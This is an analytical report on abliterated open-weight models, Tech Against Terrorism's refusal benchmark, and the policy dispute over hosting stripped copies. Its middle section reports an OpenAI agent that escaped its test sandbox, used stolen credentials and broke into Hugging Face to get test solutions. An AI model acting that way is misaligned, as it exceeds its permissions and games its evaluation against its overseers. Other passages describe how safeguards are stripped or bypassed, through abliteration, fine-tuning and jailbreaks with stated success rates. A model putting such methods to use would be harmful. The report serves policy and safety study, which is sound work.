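A stripped model follows its user's instructions more readily than the original did, and the user can switch it off. Control of each copy has passed from the developer to whoever downloads it. This differs from what researchers usually mean when they worry about loss of control, which is an AI system that acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and that those people cannot stop.

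Hadley is right in that narrower sense. Tech Against Terrorism put it more carefully in July, when it warned that developers are "inadvertently creating models they cannot control". The two problems could overlap if a future model were dangerous even without a malicious user, because nobody would be able to shut down every copy. The October tests measured how models answer people's requests, so they offer no evidence about that possibility.

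Policymakers and the press have already noticed stripped models. WXXI News reports that members of the US House of Representatives attended a demonstration of abliterated models in April. In May, The Irish Times pointed out that altered copies complicate attempts to regulate AI through its developers, and CAISI's July assessment names abliteration as a weakness of open-weight models.

### What the group asks for

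Tech Against Terrorism doesn't oppose open weights. In July it said it was "not arguing for a ban on open models", and according to CBS News, its October report calls for neither a slowdown in AI development nor an end to open-weight release. The group recommends that developers test how hard their models are to strip, filter dangerous material out of the training data, let accredited testers try new models before release, and hold back any that fail a common test. It also recommends that hosts make stripped copies harder to find and obtain, and that governments fund independent benchmarks and research into safeguards that resist removal. By the group's own reasoning, the steps before release matter most, because nobody can undo a release.

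## The case for keeping modified models available

Tech Against Terrorism sent its findings to the companies named in its report on 8 October, a day before publication, and invited comment. Yacine Jernite is head of machine learning and society at Hugging Face, which hosts thousands of models with their safeguards removed. He told CBS News that the benchmark was welcome as "one signal amongst many" for guiding safety research, but called some of the recommendations incompatible with open research. He said they went beyond what groups that include academics and open-source developers usually propose, and could make the wider AI ecosystem less safe.

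In his published remarks, he doesn't specify which recommendations he meant, but two seem likely. According to The National, Tech Against Terrorism wants hosts to keep stripped and other modified copies out of search results if they fail an independent test, and to verify the identity of anyone who wants access. It also wants developers to withhold new models that fail a common test. If that test used the October benchmark's pass mark, and new models did no better than the 134 ranked ones, developers would have to withhold about 60% of them. Outside researchers would then lose access to the models whose weaknesses most need study.

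Jernite also said that, according to research, people should not equate "abliterated" with "harmful". He argued that a model may refuse a request because the request looks harmful, and that this can also rule out helpful uses. His example was a break-in at Hugging Face.

### The July 2026 break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It ran them as an agent, a program that lets a model take a long series of actions on its own. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of what followed. The agent escaped its sealed test environment through a previously unknown flaw, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test's solutions, and broke in to get them. OpenAI says the agent also used stolen credentials and other previously unknown flaws. Between 9 and 13 July the agent took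 about 17,600 actions and reached five datasets that appear to be related to the test.

Hugging Face's security team couldn't practically review that many actions by hand, so it turned to AI. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team first sent the attack logs to leading closed models. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026), citing Hugging Face's later account, identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

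The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, on its own computers. It used the model to rebuild the timeline, decode most of the disguised commands and work out which credentials the agent had touched. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days, and that none of the attack data or credentials left the company.

The evidence that GLM-5.2 investigated the attack well is much stronger than the evidence that it stopped it, though some retellings gave the model a larger role. Mint's *OpenAI couldn't stop its own rogue AI. A Chinese model did* quotes Jernite telling CNBC that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to contain the attack "very quickly". But the company's disclosure describes the model's job as analysing logs, and noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) notes that the agent's last action came after the security team had cut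 its network access. Faster analysis may well have helped the team decide what to shut down.

### An open model, but apparently not a stripped one

Jernite used this episode to defend abliterated models, so it matters which kind of model his company used. The July disclosure names Z.ai's own release. noze specifies a build that Nvidia had compressed to run on less hardware. Compression stores each weight less precisely and isn't a way of removing refusals. Hugging Face's reconstruction mentions open-weight models in the plural but names only GLM-5.2. None of these accounts mentions a version with its safeguards removed.

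The incident is good evidence that refusals can obstruct people with excellent reasons for asking, and that it helps to have a capable model on one's own machines. It is weak evidence that anyone needs a model with its safeguards removed, because the model that did the work still had its trained refusals. The disclosure advises defenders to have a model vetted and ready before an attack, and adds that this is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

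Jernite's example would be stronger if GLM-5.2 had refused too, and a future open-weight model might refuse. Tech Against Terrorism wants developers to make refusals harder to remove. If Z.ai had done that, and had also trained GLM-5.2 to be as cautious about attack code as the closed models were, Hugging Face would have needed either a version with the safeguards removed or special permission from a closed model's developer.

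CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* reports that OpenAI announced on 21 July, eight days after the attack ended, that it had admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment firm Baird, argued that the American developers should keep their safeguards and give different customers different levels of access. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's co-founder, wants powerful unrestricted models for all defenders, "not just a few selected ones". A company under attack can't wait eight days for access, although it could apply beforehand. Trusted access also means sending sensitive logs to another company, which running a model locally avoids.

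Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, told the same outlet that restricting defenders while attackers have capable models puts defenders at a disadvantage. That is hard to dispute for models already in circulation, but it's a weaker reason to publish the next, more capable model, because publication is one of the ways attackers get such models.

Tech Against Terrorism's proposal for hosts covers "other modified copies" as well as stripped ones, and a compressed build like Nvidia's is a modified copy. Most ranked models failed the October benchmark, so a compressed copy of an ordinary model could easily fail too. Read literally, the proposal would then require an identity check for the compressed copy but not for the original, even if both refused equally often. Tech Against Terrorism probably doesn't intend this, but a host would have good reason to object to the wording.

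### Who wants a model that refuses less

Security work is the clearest legitimate use, because the material defenders handle closely resembles what attackers write. People employed to attack their own employer's systems, so that they find the weaknesses first, need working attack code too. SC Media reports that the co-founder of a company selling access to stripped models says defenders can move faster if they can imitate attackers, though the company has an interest in that argument. In the same report, Andrew Yoon, an AI safety specialist, predicted that people would use such models for harm.

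Modified models are also useful for safety research. Tech Against Terrorism needed versions without safeguards to show how far Llama's score fell. Researchers who want to measure how well a model can answer questions about a dangerous subject also need some way to get past its refusals.

Ordinary users also get unnecessary refusals. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) studies cases where small open-weight models refuse a harmless request because of a single word. This might happen to a programmer who asks how to "kill" a frozen program. The researchers found that rewording harmful requests also made the models refuse less, though the answers became only slightly more harmful. Refusals that depend this much on vocabulary inconvenience honest users without doing much to stop dishonest ones. However, developers can improve them with better training, so the problem doesn't by itself justify removing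 every refusal.

There is a little evidence about what people build with these models. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) identified 1,643 applications using them on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and classed 25%, or about 410, as explicitly malicious. The other 75% aren't necessarily legitimate, since a criminal has reason to describe a program innocently or not publish it at all. Still, the figure makes it hard to argue that misuse is negligible or that every application is obviously malicious.

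Abliteration is a crude way to meet most of these needs because it tends to remove different kinds of refusal together. A security analyst needs a model that will read attack code, not one that will also help someone radicalise a child. Further training on security work alone could in principle produce a more suitable model. That would take more skill and money than downloading an abliterated model, which is probably why people with legitimate purposes use abliterated models.

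### Weidmann and Arditi

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops software for removing refusals, calls the training that it undoes "censorship". He told Stokel-Walker that the edit only "turns a model into an answering machine". In May, he said in a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times that people had used his software to make more than 3,500 models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total.

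This description of the edit is close to correct, but it leaves open how much damage a model could do by answering everyone, including terrorists.

GitHub offered a related defence when the Financial Times asked about code of this kind. It said it bans material that directly supports unlawful attacks but allows source code that someone could turn into malware, because such code has educational value and benefits security workers overall. Programmers have long accepted that reasoning for attack code, which defenders study to repair the flaw it exploits. The reasoning applies less well to a stripped model's answers about explosives or recruitment, where there is often no flaw that a software company could repair.

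Andrew Arditi, whose research in 2024 helped to establish the science behind abliteration, is less sure than Weidmann and told Stokel-Walker that he feels "a bit torn". He and his colleagues could study how refusal works inside these models only because they had the weights. Developers can learn from their findings why safety training is so fragile, but the findings also made refusals easier to remove.

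### Meta's reply

Meta told CBS News that Llama 3.1 undergoes safety evaluations and risk assessments, including simulated attacks, and that the company publishes guides to using open-weight models responsibly. Meta also pointed to the model's use policy, which the company can't enforce on private copies.

The evaluations could answer Tech Against Terrorism's complaint if they measured what the model could do if it never refused, because that result would also apply to the stripped copy. Counting the original model's refusals would not help. A person close to Meta described something closer to the first kind of test in the report that The Irish Times carried, saying that Meta assesses its open models' abilities and withholds any model that poses a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds sufficient mitigations. This is a better defence than counting refusals, provided that Meta doesn't include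 trained refusals among the mitigations. In the same report, Google, whose open models people also strip, called abliteration "a known technical challenge facing all open models".

### The wider case for open weights

By early August, more than 270 companies and organisations, including Hugging Face, Meta, Google and Nvidia, had signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July. The letter argues that open weights let outsiders examine models for faults that a closed model's developer might miss or hide. It also argues that open weights let organisations keep their data private, adapt a model to their needs and avoid depending on one supplier, and that competition keeps prices down and spreads control of the technology among more people.

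Outside scrutiny has produced real results, including Arditi's discovery. But the letter relies heavily on a comparison with open-source software, where many people can find a fault and users install the repair because they want it. Someone who has downloaded a model with its safeguards removed wants it to answer everything and will ignore a safer version.

The argument about control is stronger. In *Guardrails Under Test*, Hadley counts it as an advantage of closed models that a developer can withdraw access when a government sees a security risk. A hospital or foreign ministry that relies on such a model may see that power as a reason to run an open one instead. Hadley himself lists privacy, legal compliance and national independence among the reasons organisations choose open weights.

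The computer scientist Andrew Ng makes a more combative case in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026). He argues that openness makes AI safer because people can examine it, and that some developers of closed models exaggerate the danger to hold back competitors. But he accepts that models should refuse some requests, such as those for detailed directions to harm people. Models with their safeguards removed lack those refusals, so even a strong supporter of open weights has reason to dislike them.

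Both sides have financial interests. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that chip companies gain from having more models in use, while OpenAI and Anthropic earn their revenue from access to closed ones. The companies' positions don't always match these interests. OpenAI later signed the letter, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), and Anthropic, which did not, says it has never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

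### What Tech Against Terrorism disputes

A person can think that open weights are valuable, or that modified models have legitimate uses, and still reject the claim that websites should host stripped versions without restriction. CrowdStrike signed the July letter, and its chief executive, Kurtz, later told Stokel-Walker that abliterated models were "certainly problematic". The letter itself acknowledges "real and distinct risks", including that modified versions are hard to trace.

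Tech Against Terrorism agrees that open weights are valuable. Hadley calls open models "among the most valuable developments in the field" and thinks the future of AI probably depends on them. He opposes a general ban, but says that when a model is highly capable and its safeguards prove removable, the right response may be a controlled release or no release. That could substantially restrict open weights for the most capable models.

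The group also seems to accept that some people have good reasons to use modified models. As quoted by The National, it recommends letting people who verify their identity obtain even copies that fail a test, and says hosts should work "with open-source developers rather than against them". CBS News describes the proposal more severely, as a ban on modified models in public repositories. The quoted wording, which describes restricted access, is the better guide to the proposal.

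Tech Against Terrorism plainly rejects unrestricted public hosting. Jernite didn't defend it either, and said that Hugging Face regularly acts against models that break its content policy. Both sides therefore accept some limits, but disagree about whether removing a model's refusals is enough reason to impose them.

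## Whether a stripped version gives an attacker real help

The dispute over hosting depends largely on how much a stripped version can help someone carry out an attack. It helps only if it answers the request, the answer is correct, and the answer adds something to what the attacker could have found with a search engine. The attacker then needs the skill, money and equipment to act on it.

The October benchmark tested willingness alone, as CBS News reports, so the evidence on the other steps has to come from elsewhere.

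An invented example shows how much the other steps matter. Suppose a stripped version answers 90% of requests, half of its answers are correct, a fifth of the correct ones contain something a search would have missed, and one attacker in ten could act on that. About nine requests in a thousand would then lead to real help. If the unmodified version answers 16.9% of requests, as the average standard model did for a supposed researcher, fewer than two in a thousand would. Stripping multiplies the help by about five, but both amounts are small because so few requests get through the later steps. With a better model or a more skilled attacker, the same fivefold increase could matter a great deal.

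### Whether the answers are correct

A recruitment message can work without being accurate, but a mistake in chemistry can ruin an attack or injure the attacker. The Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes a former Boko Haram fighter who told the Cambridge researcher Antonia Juelich, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy." The fighter may have been wrong about the accuracy, since people usually consult a chatbot on subjects where they can't check the answer themselves.

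Llama 3.1 8B, whose score fell from 97 to about 3, is a weak source of technical advice by the standards of late 2026. Meta reported in 2024 that it scored roughly a third on GPQA, a graduate-level science test with four options per question, which is not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The leading models now score above 90%. The stripped Llama's 20 points about a sham charity may well have been sensible, because that subject needs little specialist knowledge, but its answers on chemistry or biology deserve much less trust. A stripped version of a recent, much larger model is more worrying, and the Llama result is a poor guide to such a model's technical knowledge.

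Removing a model's safeguards might also make its answers worse. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, looked for such side effects by having two open-weight models, one from Google and one from Alibaba, bet each week on whether 60 shares on the Warsaw Stock Exchange would rise or fall. The unmodified and stripped versions of each model received identical evidence over 18 weeks and made every bet five times, for a total of 21,600 decisions. The unmodified versions never refused to bet, so any difference between the versions had to be a side effect of removing the safeguards.

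The stripped versions were more optimistic. Google's model bet on a rise 12.2 percentage points more often after stripping, and Alibaba's 7.4 points more often. The gap persisted in weeks when the market fell. Both stripped versions also used fewer words of doubt when asked to criticise their own decisions. In Alibaba's model, these fell from about 3.5 per 100 words to 1.3. Stated confidence rose clearly in Alibaba's model and fell very slightly in Google's.

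If this pattern holds elsewhere, a novice reading a stripped model's answer would see fewer warnings that it might be wrong. That would make mistakes harder to catch, even if the model made no more of them. But the experiment used one task in one language, and the same person made both stripped versions, so the pattern may not extend to questions about weapons.

The experiment can't show whether stripping destroys knowledge, because none of the versions could predict share prices. It does suggest that the models could still follow instructions. Every answer came back in the required format, and Alibaba's model did equally well on the other checks before and after stripping. Google's model did slightly worse afterwards. When asked what would change its answer, it named a specific price or level 85% of the time, down from 95%.

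Fafuła had to discard one complete run because the stripped copy of Google's model came with an outdated settings file that garbled the instructions. Most people who download such a copy wouldn't notice the fault, so some public copies probably perform worse than they could for reasons unrelated to the removal of refusals.

Hadley accepts that removing safeguards from the very largest models is uncertain and can damage them. The side effects in the mid-sized models Fafuła tested look too mild to protect anyone. How much help an attacker gets probably depends far more on the original model's knowledge than on the effects of the edit.

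### What the answers add to a web search

Uplift is the help a model gives beyond what a person could get from ordinary public sources. The usual objection to warnings about AI and terrorism is that uplift is close to zero because the information is already online. Weidmann, who develops software for removing models' refusals, made a version of this argument in an NPR report carried by WXXI News. He compared AI models to a search engine, which criminals use along with everybody else.

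In its July pilot, Tech Against Terrorism tried to test whether the model's answers gave more help than a web search would. For each request, an automated agent ran the equivalent web searches and gathered what a competent person could have found in a similar time. The graders then compared the model's answer with that material. Tech Against Terrorism reports that around a third of the answers gave usable help beyond what a web search easily finds.

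A third of all responses is a surprisingly large share, because the models refused outright in 57% of cases and only the other 43% could have contained any help. If a third were more helpful than the search, then about three-quarters of the responses that weren't outright refusals were. The 43% includes the 15% of all responses that opened with a refusal and then supplied the material anyway, which the testers call "hedged compliance".

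The group's definition of uplift may explain part of this. Hadley counts an answer as uplift if it gets someone to a result faster or more reliably, even if they could have reached it without the model. Convenience is real help, especially to an impatient or disorganised person. But the comparison limits the search to about the time a competent person would need, and a plotter may have months. Someone who spends several weekends reading could close much of the gap the graders measured.

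The pilot is also evidence that uplift isn't limited to stripped models. Only two of the 27 models were stripped, so they produced about 7% of the responses if the testers divided the requests evenly. Even if all of those responses gave uplift, about 28% of the other models' responses must have done so too. Hadley reports that 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond the search results. At least 13 of those 15 still had their safeguards.

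Comparing a stripped model only with a search engine is therefore not enough to judge the effect of stripping. An attacker who can't get a stripped model can still try an ordinary chatbot, claim to be a researcher and try another chatbot if the first refuses. Stripping adds only the help that the attacker would not have got from a search engine or ordinary chatbots. For easy requests, this may be very little. It should be greater for subjects where ordinary models' safeguards work well, and the October figures for requests with a stated purpose suggest that many ordinary models refuse most of the time.

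*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) provides better evidence that AI can beat the web. In the study, novices worked on biology problems on a computer. Those with only the internet got about 5% right, while those who also had AI models got over 17%. The paper describes the novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and their accuracy was about three and a half times as high. The two groups did about equally well on one set of long-form virology questions, but the overall result is still evidence against the claim that AI merely repeats what a search would find.

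Hadley's main reply to the objection is that the help may come in small amounts over a long conversation, rather than as the one decisive secret people imagine. A model can correct a misunderstanding, resolve a doubt or treat the person's plan as worth pursuing. In the NPR report carried by WXXI News, Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at NCITE, said this encouragement worried him more than the information did. He described the "bubbly persona" of some stripped models and imagined its effect on somebody with no other social contact.

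A search engine doesn't offer that kind of attention, so the objection doesn't directly address it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*, Klempner (2026) argues that extremists' lack of ability has limited mass-casualty attacks more than a lack of intent. If that's right, encouragement matters less than practical instruction for the deadliest plots. Encouragement could matter more for a knife attack, which needs little expertise. Neither the pilot nor the October edition tested long conversations with vulnerable people.

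### Whether a novice can use the answers

The best evidence on this question is a laboratory study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to carry out harmless tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

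The participants worked on their own for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in up to 39 four-hour sessions. They had an equipped laboratory, but nobody told them how to use it or which supplies they needed. The people who judged their results didn't know who had used AI.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference slightly favors the group without AI, but it is far too small to mean anything.

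The trial did find smaller signs of help. Among people with AI, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without it, and they succeeded about six days sooner. They also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Using a statistical model that combined the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made a person 1.32 times as likely to finish the central tasks. Since 6.6% finished without AI, that would mean about 9 people in 100 finishing instead of 7. The plausible range ran from about a third less likely to slightly more than twice as likely.

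So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, even if AI had doubled the odds of finishing, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of producing a significant result. It is good evidence against a very large effect, such as half the novices with AI succeeding, but not against a moderate one.

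When participants had to assemble DNA, the models often gave them wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with AI ordered their first supplies sooner than those without it, but were no more likely to order the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show what a careful hand movement or a healthy dish of cells looks like. Participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells than those who used it less, perhaps because novices who can't recognise a bad answer also don't know what to ask next.

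AI could help so much with computer problems and so little in a laboratory because a correct answer completes the task on a computer, while a person in a laboratory still has to carry it out.

### How far the trial speaks for late 2026

Hong and colleagues used models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with their safety classifiers, the filters that screen requests and answers, switched off. Participants therefore faced fewer restrictions than the public did, although the models presumably kept their trained refusals. The models were among the best in the world at the time, and stronger than nearly any stripped model a person could have downloaded that summer.

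That is no longer true. On most estimates, the best open-weight models trail the closed ones by about four to ten months, so in December 2026 they should roughly match closed models released between February and August. Unless the edit damages them badly, the best stripped versions are now probably more capable than anything the novices used. A person may need to rent servers to run them.

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that models now outperform experts with doctorates at writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. Troubleshooting is the kind of help the novices lacked. However, models were already doing well on written biology tests before the trial began, and that success didn't carry over to the laboratory. Better test scores are therefore a reason to expect more uplift, but they can't be used to estimate how much.

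People have also become more practised at using AI. In the trial, 40% of those with access never uploaded a picture for a model to examine, even after four hours of training. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst that leading models could do. By late 2026 the average effect is probably larger than they found, and the few people with both some training and a strong model may benefit far more than the average.

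In other ways the trial was easier than a real plot. The researchers provided the laboratory and supplies, which an attacker couldn't get from a chatbot, and the participants had no reason to hide what they were doing.

The trial also concerns one of the hardest things a terrorist could attempt. A vehicle attack requires almost no technical skill, so nearly anyone could follow a model's advice, but it would add little to what they already know. A good model could add much more to a biological attack, but most people couldn't use the help. Models may help attackers most with tasks of intermediate difficulty, such as making conventional bombs, avoiding surveillance or fixing a device that doesn't work. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that AI companies should take conventional attacks about as seriously as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. The trial gives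 that view some support, because it suggests that the more exotic attacks have obstacles that a chatbot doesn't remove.

### Known cases of use

Tech Against Terrorism found only one extremist use of a stripped model, a chatbot that a self-described National Socialist sold for $14.88. Hadley told LBC that the seller took a stripped model and "gave it a persona", but ENTER.CO reports that the seller used a modified model to train a chatbot. The difference matters because a persona can be a page of instructions that leaves the model's knowledge unchanged, while training on extremist texts could give it new material.

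LBC also credits this chatbot with the test answers that CBS News attributes to a stripped Alibaba model. CBS News is probably right, because it mentions the extremist chatbot separately. If so, those answers don't show what the chatbot told its paying customers, unless the seller built it from the same copy of the Alibaba model.

The chatbot is evidence that somebody saw a market, not that anybody planned an attack with it. Hadley's stated fear is recruitment, particularly of a vulnerable teenager with "a Nazi coach on call". LBC reports that children aged 11 to 15 made up 36% of referrals to Prevent, Britain's counter-radicalisation programme, in the year to September 2025. That figure shows why the fear is reasonable, but it covers referrals of every kind and has no known connection to stripped models.

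The finding of a single extremist use concerns only stripped models, while the group's incident tracker covers AI of any kind. The tracker lists over 30 public cases in which AI gave practical help with terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. These cases involved at least 11 AI tools and are linked to more than 70 deaths. If both the finding and the tracker are right, at most one of these cases involved a stripped model.

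The National's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026) describes the car bombing near the Red Fort in New Delhi in November 2025, which killed at least a dozen people. A member of the group behind it had used ChatGPT and YouTube for research. The plotters had other sources, so the deaths "linked to" AI in the tracker are those in attacks where AI played some part, and many of those attacks might have happened anyway. Digital Public Square's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* describes another attack in which the shooter allegedly used ChatGPT for planning, and mentions similar suspicions about violence in Florida and in Pirkkala, Finland.

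The most detailed study of an armed group also found that members used ordinary chatbots. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* describes Juelich's 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram in northeast Nigeria. The interviewees said both of the group's main factions had used AI for planning, weapons and security. Small Wars Journal (2026) lists ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek among the tools, and reports that members got around refusals with jailbreaks, false pretexts and multiple accounts. Two of those services run on open-weight models, but the developers operate the services themselves, so they aren't stripped versions.

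But according to ADF Magazine, the people Juelich interviewed were last involved with the groups in 2024. Hugging Face then had about a tenth as many abliterated models as in May 2026, and new ones took weeks to appear. The study is strong evidence that a terrorist group can make AI part of its routine, with special units and internal training, but it can't show that such a group would pass over stripped models today.

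More recent evidence weakly supports the same conclusion. According to DW, two researchers who monitor extremist channels found supporters swapping prompts and splitting the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. Stripped models are free, so people who pay for an ordinary chatbot either haven't heard of them or prefer the better product.

### The argument over what terrorists will adopt

Three British security scholars argued in May 2026 that generative AI makes some of terrorists' work more efficient but gives them little new. They pointed out that terrorists have generally chosen tools that are cheap, reliable and easy to get. Terrorists were using knives and vehicles while political leaders were warning about weapons of mass destruction and devastating cyberattacks. Al-Qaeda put substantial resources into chemical and biological weapons around the turn of the century but never demonstrated a working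 capability.

These sceptics expect terrorists to use AI, mostly for propaganda and research, but doubt that the results will be dramatic. Everyone else can produce more material too, so extremist propaganda has to compete for attention, and religious movements may lose credibility if followers think a machine wrote their message. The sceptics also worry that governments will spend money and time on imagined catastrophes instead of more likely attacks.

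Hadley agrees with nearly all of this but draws the opposite conclusion about stripped models. If terrorists like tools that are cheap, simple and easy to adapt, a stripped model on a private computer should suit them very well. It needs no account, leaves no records with a company, and keeps working even if its developer objects.

His argument is persuasive about small models. A stripped model on a laptop is cheap and easy to use, but less capable. The strongest open models need equipment that few individuals own, and renting servers costs money and creates records, which makes these models less attractive. Hadley answers that somebody could run a powerful stripped model as a service for anyone with an account. That would solve the hardware problem, but users would again depend on a provider that can see their conversations and that the police can investigate.

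An ordinary chatbot meets the sceptics' criteria even better, because it is already on most people's phones and gives better answers. As long as ordinary models keep answering people who lie about their purpose, an attacker has limited reason to look for anything else. According to CBS News's account of its October report, Tech Against Terrorism expects terrorists to turn to stripped versions because closed models will typically refuse. That forecast is plausible, and it implies that better safeguards on ordinary chatbots would push some users towards stripped ones. Those safeguards would still hinder people who give up or settle for a weaker model.

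The two sides also disagree less than it first appears, because the sceptics make a claim about effects and Hadley's is mainly about availability. Terrorists could adopt stripped models widely and still only save some time. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* forecasts a similar change, one that is "cumulative rather than revolutionary". In *Making nightmares into reality*, Klepper (2025) reported for the Associated Press that militant groups were experimenting with AI without being sure what to do with it. Juelich's interviews suggest that Boko Haram, at least, had got well beyond that stage, which counts against the sceptics on adoption. But her findings on effectiveness rest on what former members remembered and believed.

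### Why the traces are few, and what would settle it

OpenAI's safety team had recommended contacting the police about the shooter in the case Digital Public Square describes, but the company didn't. The company could discuss this because the conversations were on its servers. Somebody running a stripped model at home leaves no such record. The only copy of a conversation may be on their own computer, if the software saved it at all, and investigators will usually see it only after an arrest.

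The public cases therefore overrepresent ordinary chatbots. Suppose that none of 30 public cases involved a stripped version. If all cases were equally likely to become public, stripped versions would probably account for less than about 10% of all cases. If cases involving stripped versions were only a fifth as likely to become public, the true share could be about a third. The factor of five is a guess, so the tracker isn't enough to establish how common such use is.

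Police forces could reduce the uncertainty by routinely recording whether a suspect's devices held a local model, which one, and whether the plot followed its advice. The last detail matters most because many people will soon have such models for harmless reasons. These records would lag behind events by months or years.

Experiments could produce answers sooner. Researchers could repeat the novice trial with three groups, using only the internet, an ordinary chatbot or a strong stripped model, on harmless tasks that need similar skills. If the group with the stripped model did no better than the group with the chatbot, stripping would add little for people like them, whatever the benchmark scores. The trial would need more participants or easier tasks than Hong and colleagues had, or too few people would finish again. Specialists could separately grade stripped models' answers under controlled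 conditions to show whether models that answer harmful requests do so accurately.

The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published on 15 October and co-written by Juelich, makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major cyber, biological or chemical attack using AI may happen. Making predictions in advance is useful because after an attack both sides will be tempted to say they had expected it. A single attack could reveal whether the attackers needed a stripped model or managed with an ordinary one, but it wouldn't show how common the problem is.

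## Whether developers can make safeguards hard to remove

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer influence what a version with its safeguards removed will do. According to The National and LBC, Tech Against Terrorism asks developers to do four things before release: test whether the safeguards can be removed and publish the results, filter the training data, give accredited testers early access, and withhold any model that fails.

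### What OpenAI did to its own model

Removal resistance is how hard it is to remove a model's safeguards without ruining its abilities. The definition includes abilities because a badly damaged model may stop refusing but also stop being useful. To measure resistance, a developer would try to remove the safeguards from a copy of its model before release, then compare the copy with the original on harmful requests and ordinary tasks.

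Hadley wrote in July 2026 that he knew of no major open-weight release whose developer had published such a test. OpenAI came close in August 2025, when it released its two gpt-oss models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports what happened when OpenAI's staff tried to make the larger model as harmful as they could.

They first trained the model to stop refusing requests. The resulting model refused close to 0% of unsafe requests and kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a graduate-level science test. They then trained it further in biology and hacking, assuming a serious attacker might have real expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars.

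The biology results show that refusals can hide much of what a model can do. On one set of long questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it wouldn't answer. The altered copy scored higher than the human experts, whose score was about 20%, but it was worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory instructions. It scored a point higher than o3, then one of OpenAI's best closed models, on one of the company's biology tests and lower on the rest.

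Removing the refusals made gpt-oss almost no better at the hacking tests, because the original model had never refused them. The extra training barely helped either. Every version of gpt-oss did worse than o3, and none of the models, including o3, could complete the simulated attacks on a whole network without hints.

So Hadley's claim was too sweeping. He asks developers to try removing their own safeguards and publish the results, and OpenAI did both. But the study provides very little evidence about how hard the safeguards were to remove. Wallace and colleagues wanted to know the worst that could happen, so they used OpenAI's most effective training methods and reported that these worked. They didn't test how little effort would have been enough. A study of this kind would give the same result for a model that took a skilled team a month to strip of its safeguards and one that took a hobbyist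 an afternoon, if both ended up refusing nothing.

The study removed refusals by retraining the model, but most stripped copies in circulation are abliterated. It covered none of the subjects that make up much of a terrorist group's routine work, such as recruitment and fundraising.

In one respect, though, OpenAI's test is more useful than the one Hadley asked for. A resistance test predicts how soon a copy without safeguards will appear, which for current models is nearly always within days. People then need to know how dangerous that copy will be, and OpenAI tried to find out before it released the weights.

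### GLM-5.3, tested by a competitor

Anthropic ran a similar test on Z.ai's GLM-5.3 about a month after its release. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* attributes success rates of 64% and 92% to two techniques that did not change the weights, so the 100% presumably belongs to the abliterated copy. That would fit Stokel-Walker's report that once Anthropic had removed the model's restrictions, it complied with every harmful request in one set of tests.

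Tom's Hardware also reports that the abliterated copy still refused 6% of requests, and that a copy of the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash refused 14%. These figures probably come from a different set of requests. The change was large on either set, because the original had refused about as often as Anthropic's own models. The altered model could still do most of its normal tasks, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026).

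Stokel-Walker mentions someone outside the big laboratories who published a copy of GLM-5.3 with its safeguards removed and advertises that it refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests. If that's accurate, this person did roughly as well as Anthropic's researchers. The two probably tested with different requests, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the need for expertise isn't much of an obstacle, even for a model with 320 billion weights.

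Anthropic sells closed models, so it benefits when an open competitor looks unsafe. Its result is still easier to trust than most claims by a competitor, because anyone with the weights and enough hardware can repeat the test. The timing is a bigger problem than Anthropic's motive, because Z.ai could have run the same test in August, when a bad result might have changed its plans.

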